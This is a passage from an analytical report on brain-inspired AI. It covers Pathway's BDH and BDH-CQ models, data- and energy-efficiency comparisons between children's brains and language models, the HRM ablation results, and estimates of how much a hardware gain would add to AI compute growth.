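Pathway chose this version of BDH partly because it suits GPUs. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that training on GPUs was 100 to 100,000 times more cost- and time-effective than training variants they could run only on CPUs. They list neuromorphic chips as possible hardware for the original graph version, but all their experiments used the GPU version. Pathway (2025) announced in December that BDH ran on Nvidia's AI infrastructure and Amazon's cloud.

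### Correcting what is already stored

The example worked because the two keys did not overlap. If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with the first, and each query would also return 60% of the other value. Reusing a key causes a similar problem. If a text first places a character in Paris and later in Rome, Hebb's rule stores both cities under the same key, and a query returns a blend of the two.

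The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, fixes the second problem. Before storing a value, the model recalls what the memory already holds under that key, and then stores only the difference:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta\, k_t^{\top}\left(v_t - k_t M_{t-1}\right)$$

The number β sets how much of the difference to store. With β = 1 and the overlapping keys, the memory already returns (1.8, 0.6) for the second key, so the model adds only (0.2, 3.4).

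| Query | Correct value | Recalled under Hebb's rule | Recalled under the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (4.2, 3.4) | (3.12, 3.04) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 4) | (3.8, 4.6) | (2, 4) |

The newest value comes back exactly. The older one is still wrong, though by less than before.

Unlike Hebb's rule, the delta rule uses an error term, but each unit can compute it locally by comparing the recalled signal it receives with the value that signal should have had. Nothing has to travel back from later layers. A neuromorphic chip could apply this rule. GPUs can too, but because each update depends on the previous one, the software has to process tokens in chunks rather than all at once.

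Several large models already use the rule. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025, 80 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026, 397 billion) use a version of it with adjustable forgetting in three of every four layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (October 2025, 48 billion) has a similar mix. These models are better evidence than BDH that a memory built from local updates works at scale on ordinary accelerators.

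BDH uses the plain rule and relies on sparse keys to limit the mixing. Two random keys that each activate 5% of the neurons have an overlap of about 0.05, compared with 0.6 in the example. Kosowski and colleagues calculate that a layer with n neurons can tell apart between √n and n stored facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 32,768 neurons, that is about 180 to 33,000 facts. The lower end applies when the keys resemble one another, as keys for related topics probably do.

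### Parity with GPT-2

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH with transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on language and translation tasks. BDH did about as well with the same training data at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When they claim a match at every size tested, they are referring to a variant of BDH with extra gates, on translation.

This is a respectable result for an unusual design. The models had equal numbers of parameters, but BDH does more computation with each one. Its layers all share one set of weights, so with eight layers each weight is used in eight multiplications per token, compared with one in a transformer. Reading and updating the memory adds more. By the paper's equations, the total is about 13 multiplications per parameter when the model handles one token at a time. The paper describes the overhead from shared weights as slight and points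 out that BDH usually needs fewer layers than a transformer.

The sparse activations don't currently reduce this total, because the simple GPU code multiplies by the zeros. A chip that skipped every inactive neuron would reduce the total to about 3 multiplications per parameter, assuming 5% of both x and y are active. The total couldn't go much lower because, as in Cetin and colleagues' sparse transformers, the model has to compute a value for every neuron to find out which ones are active.

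Kosowski and colleagues also report that BDH generally improved more per token of training data than the transformers did, which would help a developer who is short of data. Some of this advantage may come from doing more computation on each token, and a comparison at equal computation would show how much.

The memory is also large. A BDH model with a billion parameters and eight layers would hold about 2.7 billion numbers of temporary state for each conversation, or about 5 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far larger model, needs only about 0.9 gigabytes in its main cache for a million tokens. Each token uses only about a twentieth of BDH's memory, and that memory doesn't grow with the length of the text, so on very long texts it would eventually be smaller than DeepSeek's cache. But a company serving many users would have to store a separate copy for each one.

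### BDH-CQ's 118 puzzles

In August 2026 Pathway published results for BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters that it built on the same architecture. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a rule, such as "keep the cells that are filled in both panels", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

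BDH-CQ reads the examples one at a time and updates its memory after each. It then transforms an internal state several times and turns only the final state into an answer. Most reasoning models instead write out long chains of text. BDH-CQ's permanent weights don't change during either step, whereas HRM, another small brain-inspired reasoner, has to train on the examples of the puzzles it will face.

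With two attempts allowed, BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Pathway's introduction to the model (2026) gives a score of 29.4%, and the AWS Machine Learning Blog's *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* gives 29.2%. The AWS post also describes the H200 machines on which Pathway developed its models.

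The cost is less certain than the score, because the BDH-CQ paper later gives a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the setting that solved 118 puzzles, nearly four times the earlier figure. A cheaper setting in the same passage solves 111 at $0.00088 per puzzle. Engdahl and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They calculate that BDH-CQ costs about one-eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scores 34.2%, after a recent cut in Luna's price. At the higher cost, BDH-CQ would cost about a third as much as Luna.

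Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, a result verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. BDH-CQ's stated cost is about 740 times lower, but the costs aren't quite comparable, since an API price has to cover idle machines and profit, and Pathway counted only the seconds in use. In its current form, BDH-CQ also can't use extra computing to solve the puzzles it misses, because repeating a request gave exactly the same answers. It does only grid puzzles, while Gemini can also write code and answer questions about history.

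### What the memory can hold

The most informative experiments used puzzles that the researchers generated after training the model. In one set, the examples defined a new mapping between colours, which the model had to apply to other sequences. This is the store-and-recall task from the two-by-two example, with up to eight pairs. BDH-CQ got all 96 answers right.

The model did worse on tasks that went beyond the examples it had seen. After examples of sorting two to four bars by height, it sorted five bars almost perfectly, but it sorted only 1 of 24 sequences of eight correctly. In a rerun, one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model succeeded every time it had to rotate and move a pattern at once, but it failed all 72 times when it had to swap two colours and move the pattern. It often failed at the swap alone.

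BDH-CQ also solved 60% of the puzzles in ConceptARC, a collection sorted by concept. That score is weak evidence of general skill, because ConceptARC was also part of the training data. Even there, the model solved some but not all of the test grids in 52 of 160 puzzles, so it often hadn't learned the rule well enough to apply it consistently.

### Who has checked the results

Pathway (2026) reports in its press release that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Richard Zhong of New York University reproduced the ARC score. The release also lists Kaiser among Pathway's investors and advisers. Zhong is a co-author of the BDH-CQ paper, as is Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI, who carried out another audit. The auditors sent puzzles to the running system without access to its weights, so they could confirm the answers but not how Pathway had trained the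 model.

Pathway doesn't claim that ARC Prize verified the score. The evaluation puzzles have been public since 2019. Engdahl and colleagues say they kept the puzzles out of training, but part of the training data is private, so outsiders can't fully check this. The original language results have been checked even less. One anonymous replication exists, but its losses don't fall as the models grow. That suggests a fault in the set-up, so the replication is weak evidence for or against the results.

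An unsigned critique on the Hugging Face page for *BDH-CQ* (2026) raises the main objections. Pathway keeps the exact update rule and training recipe secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the model. The paper also doesn't compare the model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, or test it with the memory or the repeated internal steps removed. The low cost could therefore come from specialisation, and a small transformer might do just as well. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde describes a cheap ARC solver built on a transformer, though it learns a separate code for each puzzle. The critique wrongly says the paper leaves unclear whether the examples trigger weight updates, since Engdahl and colleagues state that no parameters change.

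Pathway concedes that its model is specialised and the commercial ones are general, but argues that the result still matters because its model reasons with a small fraction of their computation. It invites outsiders to test the system through an API. It also reports early experiments in which models of 1 to 600 billion parameters followed the usual scaling laws. Pathway hasn't published the data, and a training run at 600 billion parameters would be far stronger evidence than anything it has released.

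The secrecy is the more serious problem for learning about Hebbian memory in particular. Engdahl and colleagues call linear attention the simplest case of their memory update, but the actual update could be quite different. BDH-CQ shows that a small model can learn a rule from examples without changing its weights, but not that Hebb's rule is the reason it can.

### Local memory without local hardware

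The largest-scale evidence on fixed-size memory comes from Alibaba's models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has about 400 billion parameters, while published tests of Pathway's BDH stop at a billion. Qwen3.5 uses fixed-size memory in most of its layers but keeps ordinary attention, which stores a record of every token, in a quarter of them. This suggests that fixed-size memory saves work on long texts but doesn't yet fully replace that record.

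The saving applies in training as well as in use, because the computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text. It comes from the algorithm, so developers can get it on the GPUs they already own. BDH has no other measured saving in training computation. GPT-2 is also a weak baseline, because developers have improved the transformer considerably since 2019. BDH's advantage per token of data would matter more if it held against a modern design.

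No leading developer is known to use BDH, and Pathway says it is only beginning to look for applications with partners. A neuromorphic chip could run this kind of memory with less energy by updating each connection where it is stored. But before models could learn permanently from what they read, someone would have to find a rule for moving the temporary changes into the permanent weights, and researchers can look for that rule on GPUs.

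## What brains show about learning efficiency

Dragon Hatchling can't turn what it reads into permanent memory, something a brain does every day. Advocates of brain-like AI often sum up such differences by saying that brains learn more efficiently. Some mean that brains need less data, others that they need less energy, and others that they can keep learning without forgetting. A better chip would affect each of these differently.

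Language researchers claim that brains learn from less data than AI models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that a leading model needs orders of magnitude more words than a person hears in a lifetime. Chip designers claim that brains learn with less energy, usually citing the brain's 20 watts. Intel and other developers of learning chips hope to copy the brain's ability to keep learning. People do forget a great deal, but learning Spanish doesn't make them catastrophically forget their French.

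### Words heard and words read

By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 0.75 words per token, that is 11 trillion words, or 220,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, which raises the ratio to over 500,000.

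These ratios exaggerate the gap, because the models also learn chemistry, programming and dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would give a model about as many words as a child encounters and test what it learns about language. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 they may go through the text no more than ten times.

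The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't, as in "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues collected these results:

| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
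| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | about 90% |
| Several people's judgements combined | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, it scores close to an individual person. But most of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed made three to ten passes through their training text, while a child hears each sentence once. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model.

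BLiMP is also a narrow test. Charpentier and colleagues found that some small models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on a set of rarer constructions that linguists often discuss in debates about innate grammar. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. BabyLM models also can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that transformers develop the circuits for this only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than an entrant may train on, even with ten passes over the data.

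Progress has been slow lately. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's 63.0 on language tasks, and the best scored 58.4. Only leaderboard scores are available so far for 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their own model led the 10-million-word track on 8 September with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, some of them correlations with human behaviour. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the GPT-2 baseline's score as 37.38. Ten of the leading entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, and between 36% and 41% on everyday physical judgements, where guessing would give 37.5%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in early May.

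Copying how children learn has not produced the best models. A BabyLM participant wrote in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from human language acquisition can help. But the most popular idea, presenting simple text before complex text, hasn't consistently improved scores, and Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or training objective worked best. Speech addressed to children also doesn't seem to train the models better than other text. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models had the same BLiMP score whether their 4.3 million words of training text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

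Several leading entries instead get help from larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026), which ranked first in the multilingual track at the time of submission, learned from text that a large language model had condensed and translated. This may be a good way to use limited text, but the large model needed far more words than a child hears to learn how to do this.

### Twenty years at 20 watts

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses

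$$20\ \text{W} \times 20 \times 8{,}766\ \text{h} \approx 3.5\ \text{MWh}$$

DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 700 watts each, that is

$$2{,}788{,}000\ \text{h} \times 0.7\ \text{kW} \approx 1{,}950\ \text{MWh}$$

or as much as about 560 brains use in 20 years. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which works out to 21,600 megawatt-hours, or about 6,200 brains. Both totals leave out cooling, the rest of the servers and earlier experiments. The figure for the brain leaves out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much.

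Converting an Alibaba model into SpikingBrain2.0 took 1.9 megawatt-hours, assuming 400 watts per A100. That is about half of what a brain uses in 20 years, but it excludes the energy Alibaba used to train the original model.

### Evolution, senses and millions of users

People who think the comparison is unfair to AI also point out that evolution shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody includes its ancestors' energy or experience in the total. Linguists have long debated a version of this argument, Noam Chomsky's claim that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate constraints. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted this claim nor shown that such constraints are necessary.

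The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, while V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The genome is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, but it could hold a wiring plan and a set of learning rules. If so, evolution's main contribution was a good learning algorithm, and developers might be able to find one too.

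Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that this evens out the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes per second, they have delivered about 115 terabytes, compared with roughly 60 terabytes of text for V3. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk at close to the usual age. BabyLM's results with pictures are also discouraging, since no entry beat the organisers' text-and-image models in 2024 and only one model entered that track in 2025. Acting may matter more than seeing, since a child can drop a cup to find out what happens, but BabyLM doesn't test this.

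The last reply is that one trained model can serve millions of people, while every person has to learn from scratch. Divided among 10 million users, V3's training energy is about 195 watt-hours each, as much as a brain uses in ten hours. This largely answers the complaint about training energy, though running the model takes energy too. It doesn't help with data, because a developer who has run out of good text doesn't get more by adding users.

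### Keeping old skills

The brain probably avoids catastrophic forgetting partly by using two memory systems. According to an influential theory from the 1990s, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly alongside older knowledge. Developers also use replay, including in one of the methods compared with Loihi 2.

To reduce forgetting in a BabyLM model, Yang and colleagues gave it further training that hid more of the local clues, so that it had to use earlier information. They also trained it to keep its old predictions on ordinary text. In two runs from the same starting model, this gave better overall results than continuing the training. The gain was small, with the leaderboard score rising from 42.02 to 42.25 between their two models. They also found that recovering a skill on familiar items didn't guarantee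 that the model could apply it to new ones, so a test that uses only old questions can miss some forgetting. These methods change only what the model trains on and how, so they don't require a special chip.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablation

A brain-inspired system can learn well for reasons that have little to do with the brain. The clearest case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes the model's results to a design that copies the brain's hierarchy and its processing at several speeds. A slow module plans, a fast one works out details, and they take turns updating a shared internal state. Sapient reported that HRM, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, scored 41% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which BDH-CQ later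 scored 29.5%.

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles and then changed its parts one at a time, a method called ablation. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ablations used the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
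| Allow one round of refinement in training, compared with none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes in training, compared with one | Doubles |
| Train only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by up to 4 points |

The hierarchy therefore explains at most a small part of the result. Even the 5-point gap may have another cause, because HRM used more computation than the transformer, and ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. The refinement loop, which feeds the model's answer back in so the model can improve it, mattered much more, mainly in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

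The claim that HRM learned from 1,000 examples also needs explaining. HRM trained on the worked examples of the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the answers it had to produce, and on up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured variants of each. It received an identification number for each puzzle instead of the examples, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose number it hadn't seen in training. This is quite different from a child solving a new puzzle after seeing three examples.

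Later work fits ARC Prize's findings. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model dropped the two-module hierarchy and applied one small network repeatedly. It scored 45% with 7 million parameters, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The same survey lists 20% to 34% for CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that HRM's gains may come largely from repeated computation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues attribute much of the Tiny Recursive Model's score to trying many variants of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. All these systems learn by backpropagation and run on ordinary GPUs.

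AXIOM, from the company VERSES, is further from standard AI because it doesn't use backpropagation. It draws on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. In 2025 VERSES tested it on ten simple video games, with 10,000 steps of play in each, and reported that it did at least as well as DreamerV3 and BBF, two leading methods for learning games from few attempts. But VERSES designed the games, and AXIOM is built to treat the screen as separate objects that move and collide, which DreamerV3 and BBF have to learn from the pixels. This built-in assumption could explain much of AXIOM's advantage, and it might not help where objects are harder to pick out.

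### NEMO: a simple language from Hebb's rule

NEMO tests more directly what brain-like learning can do, because it uses Hebb's rule and no backpropagation at all. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, simulate several brain areas, typically with a million neurons each. A neuron connects to any other neuron in its area with a probability of about 1%. At each step, only the thousand or so neurons with the strongest input in an area fire. If neuron j fires and neuron i fires one step later, the connection from j to i grows by

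$$w_{ji} \leftarrow (1 + \beta)\, w_{ji}$$

With β = 0.05, a connection doubles in strength after about 14 such events. Neurons that often fire together become connected strongly enough to keep one another active. This group of neurons, called an assembly, comes to represent a word.

The system receives two-word sentences such as "dog jumps" while the visual pattern for a dog and the motor pattern for jumping are both active. It must learn which word goes with which pattern and which word is the noun. Because "dog" occurs with many verbs, it forms a stable assembly in the noun area and an unstable one in the verb area. The system needed about 10 sentences per word, regardless of vocabulary size. It then learned the language's word order and could describe new scenes, such as a dog eating a cookie, in sentences withheld from its training.

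This is good evidence that a purely local rule can learn some language from little data, but the language is very simple. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou left out speech sounds and function words, and gave the system each scene with the actor, action and object already identified. They also set one word area in advance to connect strongly to vision and the other to movement, which gave the system structure that a child may get from evolution. They report no comparison with another learning method, and a short program that counted which words occur with which patterns might learn the same vocabulary just as quickly.

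More surprisingly, the three word orders that were hardest for NEMO to learn, all of which put the object before the subject, are also the rarest among the world's languages. If the brain learns word order in a similar way, that could explain the pattern, though other explanations are possible.

### Cost per operation and number of examples

Energy efficiency and sample efficiency are separate because they enter the energy bill through different terms. The energy needed for training is

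$$E = D \times c \times \varepsilon$$

where D is the number of words the model reads, c is the number of operations per word and ε is the energy per operation. For DeepSeek-V3, D is 11 trillion. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so c is about 300 billion by the six-operations rule. To match the total of 1,950 megawatt-hours, ε must be about 2 picojoules.

A chip changes ε, the energy used per operation. If a chip cut ε a hundredfold and did the same arithmetic, training DeepSeek-V3 would use about 20 megawatt-hours, but DeepSeek would still need 11 trillion words of text and would end up with the same model. A better learning algorithm could reduce D, the amount of training data, on any hardware.

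The difference between V3 and a child lies mostly in D. V3's training used about 0.6 joules per word. A brain that runs on 20 watts for five years and hears 50 million words uses 63 joules per word, a hundred times as much. A child's brain spends most of that energy on things other than language, so the comparison doesn't show that GPUs are more efficient than neurons. If V3 could have learned as much from 50 million words at the same energy per word, its training would have used 9 kilowatt-hours, the amount a brain uses in 18 days.

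The strongest objection to separating the two is that some learning algorithms are practical only on hardware that suits them. A data-efficient algorithm might need so many operations per word that developers can't afford to run it on GPUs. The brain may work this way. If each of its 100 trillion synapses carries a signal every one to ten seconds, the brain carries 30 to 300 trillion signals for every word a young child hears, or 100 to 1,000 times as many as V3's operations per word. These signals aren't equivalent to a GPU's operations, and few of them concern language, but the brain may learn so much from each sentence because its signals use so little energy. If so, a chip with a much lower ε would let developers raise c to reduce D.

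The evidence from BabyLM on this trade is mixed, and extra computation seems to help only if the algorithm can use it. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules limit words and passes but not operations, so entrants can spend more computation on each word. In 2024, models that made more passes over their text did better. In 2025, after the organisers limited passes, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the text-only tracks.

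The objection would be more convincing if somebody had such an algorithm. Slow hardware makes an algorithm slow to test, but it doesn't change how many examples the algorithm needs, so a large advantage should show up in small simulations. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou say that NEMO can be simulated efficiently with tens of millions of neurons and trillions of synapses, which is enough for quite large experiments. Some algorithms may show an advantage only at sizes nobody can simulate, or researchers may have neglected them because they run badly on GPUs. But so far, the models that learn the most from the amount of text a child encounters are transformers trained by backpropagation.

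## From a hardware gain to faster capability growth

A better chip could give developers a one-time increase in computing power, after which AI capability would grow at its old pace from a higher level. Or it could start a series of yearly improvements, and capability would grow faster for as long as they continued.

James Aimone, who studies neural computing at Sandia National Laboratories, asked in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) whether brain-like computing could take over from Moore's law, the decades-long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip. He thinks brain-like computing will matter mainly to specialists if it offers only a one-time gain, such as lower energy use, but would justify a large investment by the whole computing industry if it can keep improving.

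Aimone expects the lasting improvement to come from neuroscience, with new ideas driving the growth and chips following. Researchers record from more neurons every year, and he thinks each newly understood part of the brain could yield algorithms that build on earlier ones, from vision to memory to decision-making. He acknowledges that this may not happen, because neuroscientists would first have to turn their data into theories that engineers can use.

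The record since then gives Aimone little support. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the largest algorithmic gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a running memory from word to word, and Aimone had counted such networks as an early step on his path.

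A one-time hardware gain and a faster rate of improvement differ most in their timing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, splits the annual growth in training compute into faster chips (1.41 times), more chips per training run (1.69 times) and longer runs (1.53 times). If brain-like designs raised the growth from faster chips to 2 times a year, developers would have only 1.42 times as much compute after one year as they would have had otherwise, but ten times as much after 6.6 years. Their advantage would then equal that from a one-time tenfold gain, and it would keep growing.

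### What a tenfold gain is worth

The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, a one-time gain of G is worth

$$12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

of growth. With G = 10 and g = 5, that is 17 months. A thousandfold gain is worth 51 months, only three times as much as a tenfold one, because compute is already growing exponentially.

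Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of each operation every year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If algorithms and data raise efficiency 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold hardware gain equals about 10 months of that growth. If they raise efficiency 6-fold a year, the same hardware gain equals about 8 months.

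Estimates of this factor vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability.

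| Source of estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Value of a tenfold hardware gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 7 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 5 to 6 months |

The catch-up figure is the least suitable for this purpose because developers can match an existing model cheaply by training on its outputs, while those at the frontier have no better model to copy.

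The table also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute developers have. Gundlach and colleagues question this. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows.

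If all algorithmic progress worked this way, a chip that gave developers ten times the compute would also bring the algorithmic gains that normally arrive with it. The chip would then save 17 months again, the time developers would otherwise wait for that much compute. The shorter figures apply if algorithms improve independently of compute. The truth is probably in between, but the evidence is thin because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude.

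### Gains that are partial, gradual or unused

This arithmetic is right only if three unlikely conditions hold: the gain applies to all training, it arrives at once, and developers use all of it.

If a chip speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. The table shows the effect that a tenfold gain on part of the training compute would have, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and leaving out improvements in algorithms.

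| Share of training that runs ten times as fast | Overall gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 17 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 12 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 1.1 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2 days |

Chips with fast on-chip memory would mainly speed up the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning, which used to be a tiny part of training. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's pretraining cost about $200 million and its post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, cost $2 million. Post-training's share has risen since, because developers found that it improved their models more for the same money. In 2025 Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, though probably not for much longer than a year.

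The table may also understate the value of a partial gain, because developers can change how they train. If practice attempts cost a tenth as much, developers would probably use more of them.

New chips would also take time to spread, though they would spread faster than new equipment does in most industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every chip bought from today were ten times as productive, total computing power after one year would be 7.3 times its expected level. If only a tenth of the chips bought were of the new design, it would be 1.6 times the expected level after the same period.

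While a hardware gain is being rolled out, it can look like a lasting change in the growth rate. If a tenfold gain spreads evenly over three years, compute grows almost 11-fold a year during that period instead of fivefold, then returns to its old rate.

Developers may also leave extra training compute unused. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the post-training data to use more. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, which didn't always produce the best models.

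Experiments take up most research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's went into final training runs in 2024. A chip that suited experiments would therefore help far more than one that suited only the final run. This favours GPUs, because researchers try many designs and a GPU can run almost any of them. A chip built around spikes or ternary weights could help only after researchers had settled on a model that uses them.

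### Money, power and the supply of chips

A developer limited by money gains little from energy efficiency. DeepSeek-V3's GPUs used 1,950 megawatt-hours in training. Doubling that to allow for servers and cooling gives an electricity bill of about $310,000, at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. The whole run cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so electricity accounted for less than 6%. That share would be even smaller if staff were included. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training.

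If a new chip had the same price and speed as the old one but used a tenth of the energy, it would cut the cost of the run by 5%. The same budget would then buy 5% more compute. Compute already grows by that much in about 12 days.

A developer who can't get more electricity would gain much more. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, a 200-megawatt site can run about 143,000 of them. With chips that did the same work on a tenth of the power, the site could run 1.43 million and do ten times as much computation.

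But the developer would have to buy ten times as many chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $43 billion instead of $4.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so filling this one site would take more than a year of spending at that rate. Money would then limit the developer instead of power, so the chip would also have to cost about a tenth as much for the same work to bring the full tenfold gain.

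Evidence from 2026 suggests that many developers are short of chips. In November, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. It also estimated that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so neither company seems to have run out of money. Memory is also forecast to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that even the richest companies need time to build data centres.

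Power may still become the main limit. Cunningham and colleagues list both power and capital as possible constraints on future compute growth. The best measure of what low-energy hardware is worth today would be the number of sites that already have chips they can't power, but that number is unclear.

When factory capacity limits chip supply, the most useful chips are those that do the most work per square millimetre of silicon or use parts GPU makers don't need. Cerebras and Groq have an advantage because their chips don't use high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are poorly suited to these conditions because it would take thousands of either chip to hold a model that fits on four B200s.

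### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasts can double-count savings that developers already have. The measured trend in algorithmic progress already includes some of the benefit of sparse activation, because many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers.

Gundlach and colleagues trace a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to several improvements. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance of model size and data 3.7, and everything else they counted 2.6. That last factor includes mixture-of-experts models, which they credit with a twofold gain before adjusting for overlap with other improvements. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also suggests that these models gave about a twofold gain, perhaps threefold. Both estimates are lower than the sevenfold saving in operations that Tian and colleagues measured, probably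 in part because the model in Tian's study was much sparser than earlier ones.

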